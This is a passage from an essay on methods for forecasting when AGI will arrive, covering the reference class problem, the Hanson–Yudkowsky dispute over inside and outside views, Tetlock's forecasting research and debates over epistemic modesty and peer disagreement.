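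Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects the main alternative definitions of probability as well as the one based on frequencies.

The classical account of probability divides the future into equally likely possibilities, so the answer depends on how one divides it. If the options are "AGI this century" and "no AGI this century", the chance of AGI this century is one half. If they are "AGI before 2050", "AGI later this century" and "no AGI this century", it is two-thirds. The propensity account treats a probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, and that tendency can change with how the set-up is described. AI research may have a different tendency when it is described as "a new technology under development" than when it is described as "a large industry doubling its spending".

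People who regard probabilities as degrees of belief can escape the problem by allowing any beliefs that are consistent with each other. But then they have no grounds for criticising someone who gives AGI a 1% or a 99% chance this century. If they add a rule that beliefs should match known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies. Hájek concluded that the accounts that avoid the problem do so by leaving it unclear why probabilities should guide decisions.

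Hájek proposes treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. Smith's chance of benefiting given that he is English can then differ from his chance given that he has tuberculosis, without contradiction. In the same way, the chance of AGI this century given that AI resembles past growth jumps can differ from the chance given that it resembles past prophecies. This clarifies what each number means, but Hájek admits that it doesn't settle which one a person should act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that redefining probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't help until someone explains which objective considerations should constrain them.

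Defenders of outside views could cite Hájek in their defense. If every useful probability involves a choice of comparison, then inside views have the same problem. Someone who projects the growth of computing power, for example, has to choose how many past years to use, and whether to count all computers or only those used for AI.

Both sides have this problem, but that doesn't make farming a better guide to AGI. How severe the problem is depends on the quantity being estimated. Computing power is measured every year, and each measurement is of nearly the same thing, so the barrel conditions roughly hold. They don't hold for the amount of computing power AGI would take, because no one has a record of that. A forecaster taking an inside view can therefore use good statistics for some steps, while one taking an outside view of AGI as a whole has to deal with the missing record at the start.

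Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argued that the reference class problem shrinks for someone who makes many individual predictions at once, and that statistical methods can then keep it small. For example, an insurer with two models that disagree about ten thousand customers can wait a year and see which did better. The arrival of AGI is a single case, and Roth and Tolbert accept that statistics alone cannot solve the problem for single cases.

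Another response is to average many reference classes. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, did this for the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years, with classes such as the share of large animal species that died out soon after humans arrived. He combined the results with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root. A single zero would make the answer zero, so he replaced zeros and ones with the next most extreme values. He also gave some classes less weight based on intuition.

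Averaging at least stops a forecaster from relying on one convenient reference class and ignoring the others. But the disagreement about which class to use then becomes one about how to weight them. Suppose three classes imply a 1%, a 50% and a 95% chance of some great change. Their weighted average is about 15% if the lowest figure gets 80% of the weight and the others get 10% each, but about 81% if the highest figure gets the 80% instead.

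### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought the 2010 post was unfair to him, but he also replied to its argument, drawing on his idea that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. Every forecast describes the case using general concepts, which he called abstractions, and for Hanson the main question is how well grounded they are. "Output doubled in fifteen years" uses a concept that economists have measured for generations and that lies near the outside view, while "this system is improving its own intelligence" uses one much closer to the inside view.

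An example from the comments on *In defense of the outside view* shows that the shift from the outside view to the inside view can be gradual, with no single point where one stops and the other begins. If all you know about Barack Obama is that he is a man with that name, you would be right to say that he isn't the president, since hardly anyone is. If you then learn that he is a senator, and later that he has won his party's nomination, each fact puts him in a smaller class with better odds. By the time you learn that he has won the election, you are relying almost entirely on information about him in particular.

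The continuum also lets Hanson answer the claim that AGI is too new to compare with anything. In a comment on Yudkowsky (2008), *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he wrote that everything is new to us at some point, and that we always make sense of it with abstractions collected from older things. He took his own mainly from research on economic growth. Yudkowsky objected in the post that choosing "things that do sudden growth speedups" as the reference class already depends on an inside view of what matters about AI. That seems to me true of any choice of reference class, but Hanson's position allows for it.

 

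Yudkowsky asked how a discussion can continue once someone says that their abstractions are closer to the surface. He suggested listing the events used as evidence, without labels such as "singularity", and asking how much they show about the future. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI looked weak when stated this way. This is a good test, but his own reference class does no better on it. Without the label, his evidence is only that chemistry once produced life and that humans later began to design things.

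The commenters also disagreed about whether Hanson had tried to end the argument. One distinguished ending a conversation from predicting that a certain type of evidence will be weak. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's concepts were poorly grounded, so he expected arguments based on them to be unpersuasive, and saying so told Yudkowsky what might persuade him instead. Hanson added that he had only meant to warn against relying too much on the inside view, and had no objection to people exploring it. The reply was that this was little better if people could discuss Yudkowsky's arguments but lost prestige by taking them seriously.

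The commenter's distinction is a fair defence of Hanson, who went on debating the details for years. It is a weaker defence of taw, who Yudkowsky said had been the more blatant of the two.

Another commenter argued that an ideal reasoner would use all the evidence. In the commenter's view, the only reason to set details aside is that human minds handle them badly, so anyone who wants to do so should first show that this is happening. Hanson did not think the burden of proof fell on one side, because people taking either the inside or the outside view focus on some considerations and neglect others.

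Yudkowsky had touched on a possible way to settle this in his 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*. His character Plato says that we trust engineers' detailed calculations because such calculations have succeeded many times before. Plato's opponent takes this as an admission that the rule against inside views has limits. Plato's claim is also very close to Hanson's position, since it bases trust in a type of reasoning on its track record.

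### AGI arrives once, but people forecast it often

The objection is much weaker when the past cases are forecasts instead of events. AGI has never arrived, but people have often been sure that something unprecedented was coming. In 2005, Hanson proposed using cases in which someone predicted an event and said nothing else was like it. Researchers could count how many of these events happened and measure how long they took.

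Yudkowsky answered that this class was obviously biased, because Hanson had a good idea of what the data would look like when he chose it. He asked why Hanson shouldn't just as well use predictions by people whose names end in N. He wrote that in a proper outside view, you can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried "pretty much the same thing".

Hanson's class doesn't meet that standard, but it has an advantage over farming and the origin of life because all the forecasts in it, including the new one, come from human judgement. The findings on overconfidence therefore still apply even if nothing in history resembles AGI.

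But the quality of the evidence can change. *You are moving out of your reference class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, argues that historical base rates no longer apply once AI models can draft an academic paper or prove a lemma. The post is about career planning, but a similar point applies to timelines. Forecasters in 1965 had to imagine systems that forecasters in 2025 could test, so the failed forecasts of the 1960s are weaker evidence about recent ones.

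A commenter on *In defense of the outside view* sensibly argues that past failures can count against particular dates and projects but can't show that advanced AI is impossible.

A critic who rejects reference classes still needs some other way to estimate the date. In 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who tried to put a number on the date was "just... plain... screwed". In 2010 he preferred what he called the weak inside view, which uses causal reasoning to make vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very rapidly. A reader asked why his research institute existed if he could say no more than "eventually". He replied that his probability distribution peaked 20 to 40 years ahead, with a long tail. Another reader asked whether he hadn't disavowed that estimate.

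His peak ran from 2030 to 2050. The early end matches the usual guess of futurists and AGI researchers, so his causal reasoning led him to a forecast fairly close to theirs.

In 2009, Taw asked whether there was any evidence that the weak inside view did better than chance. Hanson was also sceptical, and suggested collecting a history of disputed topics, recording what kinds of argument each side used and which side was right. That would correctly treat the dispute over methods as a repeated trial.

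When the idea came up again under the 2010 post, somebody on Yudkowsky's side predicted that outside views would do steadily worse compared with weak inside views as the new case became less like the old ones. The same person saw that either side could easily cheat, since defenders of outside views could choose a reference class after learning the outcome, and defenders of inside views could pick the one person in a crowd who happened to be right. The proposed safeguard was for both sides to inspect the method and write down their predictions before anyone looked at the data.

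## The argument that models of mechanism should lead

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes working out what causes AI progress and reasoning from that instead of from reference classes. He defended this approach against Robin Hanson in 2008 and made a more general case for it in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. One chapter criticises "blind empiricism", his term for distrusting theories so much that one stops forming them. He thought many people started doing this soon after learning about the outside view.

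### Choosing a reference class

Yudkowsky describes a conversation with a start-up founder, whose product he disguised as snowshoes. The founder didn't expect the company to outgrow the average company in a related industry, which Yudkowsky called flippers. Yudkowsky replied that customers used the two products for quite different things, and asked how many people with ordinary snowshoes would be better off with the new kind. The founder thought this sounded like fantasy. Yudkowsky admits that his retelling is unfair to the other side.

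Flipper makers are a good comparison if such companies stay small because their goods are expensive to make and ship, but a poor one if a company's size depends mostly on how many people have the problem its product solves. To find out which is true, the founder needs some idea of why companies grow, and averaging the sizes of flipper companies wouldn't provide that.

AGI raises the same difficulty. Electricity is a sensible comparison for someone who thinks slow-moving offices and factories will hold AI back, as they did electricity. It is much less sensible for someone who thinks the main limit is the computing power available to a few laboratories. They disagree about causes, and more facts about electricity won't settle that. Yudkowsky thinks players of reference class tennis need an inside view anyway, because only an account of the causes can show which similarities matter.

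Choosing a reference class may still require much less causal knowledge than forecasting from causes. A homeowner can see that one kitchen renovation resembles another without knowing why renovations run late. Forecasters can also test a class without a causal theory, by checking whether it would have predicted cases they left out. So a detailed model of AI progress could be less accurate than a crude comparison with past cases.

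### Moon rockets and computer chips

A good enough theory can predict something that has never happened. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, gave two examples. Engineers plotted the course of the first moon rocket before anyone launched it, and designers can verify that a computer chip will work before a factory makes one. He called this the strong inside view and said it works when each piece of a problem is precisely predictable.

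The theory behind the first moon rocket had already passed so many tests that nobody needed a record of earlier moon rockets. Gravity acts on a spacecraft as it does on the Moon, whose motion astronomers had measured for centuries, and engineers could fire each engine on the ground. Chip designers likewise know what each component does, and as with the rocket, only the combination is new.

AGI forecasters can measure how much computing power goes into training AI systems and how fast it has grown, but they have no tested law for turning computing power into the ability to do a scientist's job. Models that give dates, such as Bio Anchors, which compares AI with the human brain, and those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore rely on assumptions to fill this gap.

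A much better theory of intelligence might not be enough either. Yudkowsky doubted that even a perfect reasoner could predict how long an AI would take to solve various problems, since that might depend on solutions nobody has explored yet.

### Conclusions without dates

Yudkowsky recommends the weak inside view for problems whose underlying causes have changed. This means using causal reasoning to draw loose conclusions, and only when the arguments strongly favor one side.

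Yudkowsky's main example is Moore's law. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had extended the curve well past the point where a thousand dollars would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers had produced Moore's law while thinking at human speed. If better-designed minds running a million times faster took over the work, progress ought to speed up. He was very confident about the direction of the change, but wouldn't say that the doubling time would halve, or even that growth would still be exponential. He didn't object to extending the curve from 2008 to 2015, when the engineers would still be human.

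In 2013 Yudkowsky compared his point about Moore's law with an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when the US Federal Reserve let inflation rise to bring unemployment down, employers and workers changed their expectations and the pattern shifted. Lucas concluded that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another. Yudkowsky's similar point was that a curve that depends on how people behave is only safe to extend while they keep behaving that way.

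This rule is awkward to apply to a timeline. If AI systems gradually take over AI research, the cause of the trend changes before AGI arrives, and there is no clear date at which to stop trusting the trend.

Hanson had limited trust in his own growth curves. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of failure between a quarter and a half, which he described as only one or two bits of surprise. So Yudkowsky's argument gives Hanson a reason to doubt a series he already doubted a good deal.

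Hanson then asked for the analysis that made Yudkowsky expect AI within the next few decades. The question was fair, because the weak inside view can't provide that analysis. To get from "progress should speed up" to a date, a forecaster needs to know the present rate of progress, the size of the speed-up and how much more progress AGI requires. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's whole argument about fast-thinking engineers and still have a median arrival date of 2030 or 2130.

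This concedes a large part of the dispute over timelines. The numbers in a forecast mostly come from measured trends or records of other cases. Loose causal reasoning can still improve the result. For example, if AI systems will speed up AI research, the later stages of progress should take less time than the trend implies. But such reasoning only adjusts a date that the forecaster got some other way.

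Yudkowsky also wondered which method had done better in the past when extending a trend and reasoning about its causes gave opposite answers. He found it hard to think of a single case, so his preference for causal reasoning was based on causal reasoning, without a track record to support it.

### Predicting before looking

Yudkowsky wants theories to face tests. When people ran experiments on AI ideas he considered important, he asked to see the code before he heard the result, so that he could try to predict it. A wrong prediction would count against his theory, but if he was right, nobody could later present the result as a refutation. One supporter with a strong technical background resisted this, and Yudkowsky suspected that the supporter thought he wanted to make predictions instead of doing the experiment.

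Yudkowsky had a similar conversation with another founder, who wanted to show users a primitive version of a web application as soon as possible. Yudkowsky predicted that users wouldn't want it, because it wasn't the best tool for anything they were trying to do. The founder was disheartened when one group turned it down. Yudkowsky thought the founder had learned very little from this, since users had never had a version good enough to test the idea.

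An example with invented numbers shows how a model can help someone learn from a surprise. A forecaster gives equal odds to two models of AI progress. If computing power matters more, there is a 20% chance that some small, cheap system will pass a hard test this year. If better algorithms matter more, the chance is 80%. Such a system then passes. The forecaster should now give the algorithm model a probability of 80%, and can revise predictions about many other tests. Someone who has only a list of how long past technologies took can't do this, because the list gives no probability for the test. They may still find the result surprising, but it is hard to know how to change their forecast.

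This advantage depends on a willingness to drop a theory that fails. Yudkowsky grants that most people find some way to keep theirs, and that they may be better off with no big theories at all. He would still rather see twenty people fail painfully until one of them learns the skill than have nobody learn it. That could be good advice for someone training to be a forecaster, but it gives people reading others' timelines a reason to suspect that most confident models come from people who haven't learned the skill.

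Critics have applied this test to Yudkowsky himself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that at each stage of his career he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about when technologies would arrive or how dangerous they would be.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The best-known evidence against relying on one big theory comes from Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, reported results from 284 experts who had made 28,000 forecasts. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives the total as more than 82,000, probably because most questions asked for three probabilities. In an example from Collins's *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, an expert divides ten points among a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Most of the experts had a doctorate,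 and they averaged 12 years in their field.

Tetlock found that forecasters' style of thinking affected their accuracy, while their political ideology and optimism made little difference. He called the two styles hedgehogs and foxes, names he borrowed from the essayist Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs have one grand theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, and apply it confidently to many subjects. Foxes are sceptical of grand theories, combine ideas from several of them and change their minds more readily.

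*Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, lists scores from Tetlock's book for people and for simple formulas. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster or method | Score |
|---|---|
| Recent base rates (two versions) | −0.045 and −0.025 |
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.010 |
| Base rates calculated with hindsight | 0.000 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Continuing each case's own recent trend (two versions) | 0.025 and 0.035 |
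| Statistical models using past values of several quantities | 0.070 |

The hedgehogs did worse than chance, and even worse on subjects in their own field than on subjects outside it. This counts against forecasting AGI from a single favourite theory. But crude outside views that simply matched the frequencies of the recent past scored as badly as the hedgehogs or worse. The methods that beat the foxes extrapolated from the record of the particular case, such as one country's economic growth. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to extrapolate from measurements of AI progress, which requires neither a theory of intelligence nor a comparison with electricity.

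Hedgehogs were also slow to learn from surprises. Collins reports that after an unexpected result, foxes changed their beliefs about 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19%. The people with the strongest theories therefore got the least of the benefit Yudkowsky expects from theories. Yet the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out. Several conflicting models of AI progress may therefore be more useful together than any one of them alone.

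Foxes were especially prone to overestimating probabilities when they considered detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked experts to judge whether Canada would break up, and then to judge a set of scenarios covering the same possibilities in more detail. The scenarios' probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes. Even with the totals corrected, foxes were no more accurate than hedgehogs. Anyone who forecasts AGI by imagining many detailed routes to it runs the same risk, since each route makes the outcome seem a little more likely.

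Hedgehogs sometimes get the most extreme predictions right. Tetlock credited them with foreseeing civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble, but they also raised many false alarms, including one about a global depression. Predictions of AGI are extreme in the same way. If AGI arrives soon, some people will have named the right year, but one such success would be little evidence of how good their method was.

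### How far the political evidence reaches

Most of Tetlock's questions had much shorter horizons than an AGI timeline. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that the published scores covered short-term forecasts of one or two years and longer-term forecasts of mostly three to five years. No 25-year forecasts and only a few 10-year ones had come due. Tetlock had nevertheless written that there was no evidence anyone could predict political or economic events ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and occasional lucky guesses.

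Some of the long forecasts have now come due, and the results are more encouraging for specialists. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. It used the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.25. Specialists averaged 0.034 on which countries would become declared nuclear powers, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. They also beat the true base rate, which nobody could have known at the time. Expertise didn't help with predicting changes to national borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092.

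The samples are small. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists on nuclear weapons, and only three countries changed status. A single base rate for every country is also easy to beat when some are known to be building a bomb. Still, the result counts against the idea that details are useless in long-range forecasts. Whether they help seems to depend on the subject, and there is no comparable test for AGI.

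The contrast between foxes and hedgehogs has also proved less reliable than its fame would suggest. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 people in a later tournament with 199 questions, which were open for an average of 109 days. People rated themselves as foxes or hedgehogs on a single question, and their answers didn't significantly predict accuracy. A longer test of open-mindedness did, but only weakly, with a correlation of 0.10. A single self-rating is a poor measure of how somebody thinks, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier finding, but it is a reason not to rely on that finding too heavily.

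Yudkowsky accepts Tetlock's result and denies that he is telling people to be hedgehogs. He thinks accurate beliefs need both theories and close attention to data, which should be used to decide which theories to keep. He points out that Tetlock has also written that even the best models are flawed but that people couldn't function without them. This is a reasonable defence of using models, since a forecaster who compares several accounts of AI progress and drops the ones that fail is behaving like a fox. But it doesn't justify relying on a single account and giving it a 95% probability.

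*Book review*, a post about *Inadequate Equilibria* on the blog *Bayesian Investor*, agrees with the complaint about blind empiricism but says Yudkowsky goes "a bit overboard" against the outside view. The reviewer contrasts his claim that the outside view fails in novel situations with Tetlock's advice to look for comparison classes even when an event seems unique, and to balance the inside and outside views. The tournament gives this advice some support, since Mellers and colleagues found that participants trained in probability, including in taking the outside view, forecast more accurately. But the training also covered several other techniques, so the outside view's contribution is unknown.

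AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* ranks 15 things associated with success for Tetlock's team in that tournament, by both their importance and the strength of the evidence. Past performance in the same broad domain comes first, use of the outside view twelfth, and breaking a question into parts thirteenth.

### When a model should override a base rate

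To deserve more weight than a base rate, a mechanism model needs a good record on questions where the two disagree, but it doesn't need to be as certain as a rocket calculation. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 10% chance of being sound and otherwise trusts the base rate. The model gives each of several independent events an 80% chance, and the base rate gives each of them 40%. Every event that happens doubles the odds that the model is sound, so four successes raise them from 1:9 to 16:9, or 64%. Every event that fails to happen divides the odds by three, so four successes and one failure leave the model at 37%. If both methods had given the events 80%, the odds wouldn't have changed. The test is valid only if the forecaster writes these probabilities down before the results come in.

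On Tetlock's evidence, the model should also have to beat a simple extension of the recent trend, which is harder than beating a crude base rate. A causal model that only reproduces the trend adds nothing while the trend lasts. It becomes useful if it can predict when the trend will change, and its builder can show this by correctly predicting some smaller changes.

Even a model that passes these tests may have an untested last step. Correct predictions about next year's AI systems support the model's links between computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, but they don't establish what score would mean that AI can do nearly all the work skilled people do. Until forecasters can check that last step against real jobs, they have good reason to keep a wider range of dates than the model gives.

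## Modest epistemology: whether to defer to the average of other people's views

Two equally clever and well-informed people may build models of AI progress that give different dates for AGI, such as 2032 and 2060. Under modest epistemology, both should move most of the way to the average opinion of their peers or of experts. Gregory Lewis, in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), argued for a strong version, in which your own conviction counts for no more than that of anyone else equally good at judging the question. Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year in a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*.

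### Opinions and past cases

People often use "outside view" both for deferring to other people's views and for forecasting from past cases, but the two draw on different evidence. To predict how long a kitchen renovation will take, someone could look up how long ten earlier renovations took or average the predictions of ten builders. The average reflects only what the builders expect, so it will be far too early if they all plan the way the thesis students did.

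Most respondents to a survey of AGI timelines presumably thought about how AI research is going, so anyone who adopts their average is relying indirectly on inside views. Deferring to others can also lead to a different conclusion than looking at past cases. The long record of failed AI predictions is a reason to be wary of a forecast of AGI in three years, but someone who defers to the people building the systems might accept it.

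Modesty and the outside view are easy to confuse because both involve setting aside your own argument and seeing yourself as one member of a group. Lewis imagines a mother who plans to bet that Google's shares will fall. Her child could point out that she would be betting against hedge funds with better information, that most day traders make little money, or that the whole family thinks it is a bad idea. Lewis counts all of these as modesty, though only the figures on day traders are a record of past cases. The two are even easier to confuse with AGI, because the closest thing to a record of past cases is a list of people's opinions about when it would arrive.

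Deference doesn't have to involve averaging. Rice points out in *Epistemic deference* that a deferential person can pick one person to follow. Somebody who copies one admired forecaster's timeline is deferential but not modest in Lewis's sense.

### Adam, Beatrice and Oliver

Lewis's main example is about two people who are equally good at identifying trees. Adam is 80% sure that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. They have told each other all their reasons and still disagree. Oliver knows their two figures and that they are peers, but nothing else about the tree. He has no reason to favour either, so he says 60%. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 60% too, because they have the same information and the right answer can't depend on which of them you are.

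Suppose they disagree in exactly this way about thousands of trees. The table gives each person's Brier score for three possible shares of oaks, and lower scores are better.

| Share of the trees that are oaks | Adam (80%) | Beatrice (40%) | Oliver (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

If 60% of the trees are oaks, Adam and Beatrice are equally accurate and Oliver beats them both. They tie only at this share, so it is the one that fits the assumption that they are peers. If the share is 80%, Adam does best and would lose by moving towards Beatrice. Whatever the share, Oliver's score is 0.04 better than the average of the other two scores. Averaging is therefore always better than choosing one of them at random, but it can be worse than listening to the one who knows more.

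The gain from averaging grows with the number of people. Lewis compares this to averaging several readings from a bad thermometer. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the average of ten readings has about a third of the typical error of one, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

AGI forecasters read the same papers and each other's forecasts, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred forecasts still has 71% of the error of a single one, and adding a million more forecasters would hardly help. A large survey can therefore look much more reliable than it is.

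Lewis wants experts' opinions to count for more than other people's. He compares most people's judgement on a specialist subject to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and nobody would average the two. He recommends following an idealised consensus of experts, which is an estimate of what someone with perfect judgement and all the relevant information would believe. You work it out from real people's opinions, abilities and known biases. For example, if better-informed people tend to give higher probabilities, the estimate should be higher still.

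### Counting an opinion twice

Adam may feel that 60% ignores what he knows about leaves. Lewis answers that Adam's 80% already summarises what he knows and makes up half of the average. If Adam moves from 60% halfway back towards his own view, he ends up at 70%, which gives his opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's. When 60% of the trees are oaks, a forecast of 70% scores 0.25, slightly worse than Oliver's 0.24.

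The same mistake can spread through a group. Suppose Beatrice takes Lewis's advice and now says 60%, while Adam still says 80%. Charlie, another peer, looks at the tree and thinks the chance is 40%, then averages his figure with the two he hears and gets 60%. The average of their three original estimates is only 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion both directly and through Beatrice, so it makes up half of his answer, while Beatrice's original opinion makes up a sixth.

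Lewis's solution is for people to keep two figures. Beatrice's 40% is her independent impression, what she would believe from her own reasoning before giving weight to other people's opinions. Her 60% is her all-things-considered credence, which also accounts for those opinions and her own fallibility. If she tells Charlie the 40%, he can average the opinions himself without counting Adam's twice.

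Forecasts of AGI often mix up a forecaster's own estimate with one adjusted for other people's views. Alexander already gives some weight to Narayanan and Kapoor's views in his timeline, so anyone who averages it with theirs counts their views twice. It would help if forecasters published both estimates, or at least said which one they were giving.

Keeping two figures also answers the worry that if everybody were modest and only averaged each other's views, nobody would discover anything. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks researchers like him should reach their own conclusions about how the economy works but, if made dictator, should carry out the policy most economists favour. Similarly, someone could spend years developing a model that predicts AGI by 2030 while thinking it is probably wrong. Lewis admits that this may be psychologically difficult, and that people who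 do groundbreaking work may need to be overconfident.

### What Aumann proved

Averaging can be the wrong method even for perfect reasoners. Lewis quotes an example from Hal Finney in which two coins are flipped out of sight. You learn that the first is heads, another person learns that the second is heads, and you each report a 50% chance that both are heads. The average of the reports is 50%. But either of you would have reported zero after learning that a coin was tails, so once you hear each other's reports, you can both be certain that both coins are heads.

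Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same prior and update it correctly on whatever each of them learns, their resulting probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

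To prove this, suppose it were common knowledge that Adam says 80% and Beatrice says 40%. Both would then know they were in a set of possible situations where Adam would say 80% whatever he had seen and Beatrice would say 40% whatever she had seen. If Adam's probability of an oak is 80% in every case he can tell apart within the set, the probability of an oak given the whole set must also be 80%. By the same reasoning with Beatrice's cases, it must be 40%. But they share a prior, so the probability given the whole set can't be both.

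Aumann's theorem doesn't specify what people should agree on, though people often take it as support for meeting in the middle. In the coin example, they agree on 100%. In a passage reprinted by Econlib, Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain that merely knowing someone's opinion gives you a powerful summary of everything that person knows, but note that Aumann's result needed many strong assumptions. Cowen and Hanson have since shown that something similar holds under weaker ones.

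AGI forecasters don't share a prior. Even without looking at any AI system, they disagree about how long to expect to wait for AGI, and Hanson and taw reached opposite answers from history alone. Two careful people could therefore exchange all their evidence, update correctly, and still give different dates.

Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and thinks its conditions sometimes nearly hold. He once spent about two months helping to write a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs. His colleague Anna Salamon had heard his reasons and still thought they should find volunteers and improvise a class. The script failed badly. Yudkowsky concluded that he was no better than Salamon at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and became reluctant to persist in disagreements with her. Outsiders at the time would have trusted him over her, so deferring to reputation would not have helped.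 He defers to Salamon because of evidence about her in particular, and he doesn't extend that deference to people in general.

### Whether Adam should do what Oliver does

Oliver has only the two opinions to go on, but Adam has also seen the tree. Philosophers disagree about whether this should make a difference.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that when you disagree with someone whose judgement is as good as yours, you should give their view the same weight as your own. He imagines that you and a friend who is equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After a hundred such disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70, and you would be almost certain that you were the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because nobody has told you the result of a single race.

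Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that this leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose you and I study the same evidence, and I give a hypothesis 80% while you give it 20%. You have judged the evidence correctly and I have badly overestimated it. If we split the difference, we both end up at 50%, however weak the evidence is. Kelly accepts that 50% would be reasonable for a third person who knew only our two opinions, which is Oliver's position, but he denies that this makes it reasonable for people who have the evidence themselves.

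Kelly also describes two peers who make the same kind of mistake. The evidence supports a probability of 30%, but one of them says 70% and the other 90%. They compare estimates and settle on 80%, which is now the reasonable belief under the equal-weight rule. Two forecasters who trust the same faulty benchmark could reassure each other about AGI in this way.

I think Kelly is right that agreement can't make a badly supported belief reasonable. But this is little help to Adam, because judging the evidence correctly feels much the same as misjudging it. Kelly himself thinks that even someone who judged it correctly should probably move somewhat toward the other view, and that many people are too confident about controversial subjects.

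Elga's own version of equal weight gives Adam more room to keep his view than simple averaging does. For Elga, a peer is someone you expected, before thinking the question through, to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed. What you learn about the circumstances of the disagreement can change that expectation. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. Even if they are usually equally good at arithmetic, the first can reasonably think the second has made a mistake, because answers that look absurd are usually wrong.

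AGI forecasters can fairly discount some opinions without assuming which date is right. For example, the dates AI researchers gave in surveys are hard to reconcile with the slow progress those researchers reported. Disagreement with a forecaster's own model is a much worse reason to discount an opinion, because the dispute is about whether that model is right.

Elga also considers the complaint that equal weight leads to spinelessness, because intelligent people disagree about almost everything interesting and you would have to suspend judgement on all of it. He denies that his view has this result. The complaint is less serious for a timeline than for a belief that is either true or false, because combining conflicting forecasts produces a wide timeline that is still an opinion someone can plan with. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2035 and another gives 10%, equal weight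 gives a 45% chance by 2035, with the rest spread over later dates.

Lewis notes that only a minority of philosophers who study disagreement hold views like his, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and stop being modest. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, argues that views that always recommend compromise are incoherent when applied to disputes about disagreement itself, but that someone can consistently compromise on many other subjects and not on that one. Lewis makes the same exception and admits that it is inelegant. The exception doesn't undermine modesty about AGI dates, but it means that modesty can't be justified by deference alone.

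### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky thinks that modest people ignore most of what they know about themselves. He tried to state their reasoning as a formal principle, which he named Rule M. It groups people under a very general description, such as "believes they have an above-average way of forming beliefs", and requires each of them to assume the group's average error rate, whatever method they use. Some people in this group trust the Bible, some trust the words of Mohammed, and some use Bayes's rule. Most of them think they are less likely to be wrong than the others.

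He then draws absurd conclusions from it. Many psychiatric patients have believed that they were far more intelligent than any human, and so far all of them have been wrong. Rule M therefore implies that the first real superintelligence should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient. Dreamers also usually believe that they are awake. If a third of the moments in which people believe this are dreams, the rule implies that you should now think there is a 33% chance that you are dreaming.

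Rule M is clearly bad. Hospital patients are a reasonable reference class to start from, but a superintelligence would have other evidence. Suppose the odds start at a million to one that anything claiming to be a superintelligence is a patient. One claimant then solves a set of problems that a superintelligence would almost certainly solve and a patient would have a one in a billion chance of solving. The odds are now a thousand to one that this claimant is a superintelligence.

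But Lewis is not committed to Rule M. He recommends asking what experts would think if they had your private evidence, and experts who saw those solutions would agree with the superintelligence but not with the patient. He also accepts that you needn't defer on some questions, such as the colour of your own desk. Whether you are awake is presumably another, since you have a detailed and continuous experience that few dreamers have, and an ideal observer would take that into account.

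Rule M describes some arguments about AGI better than it describes Lewis's essay. Taw compared the singularity with failed prophecies and gave little weight to what set it apart from them. The argument that AGI can't be near because people have always said it was near has the same form, and it would be just as convincing the day before AGI arrived.

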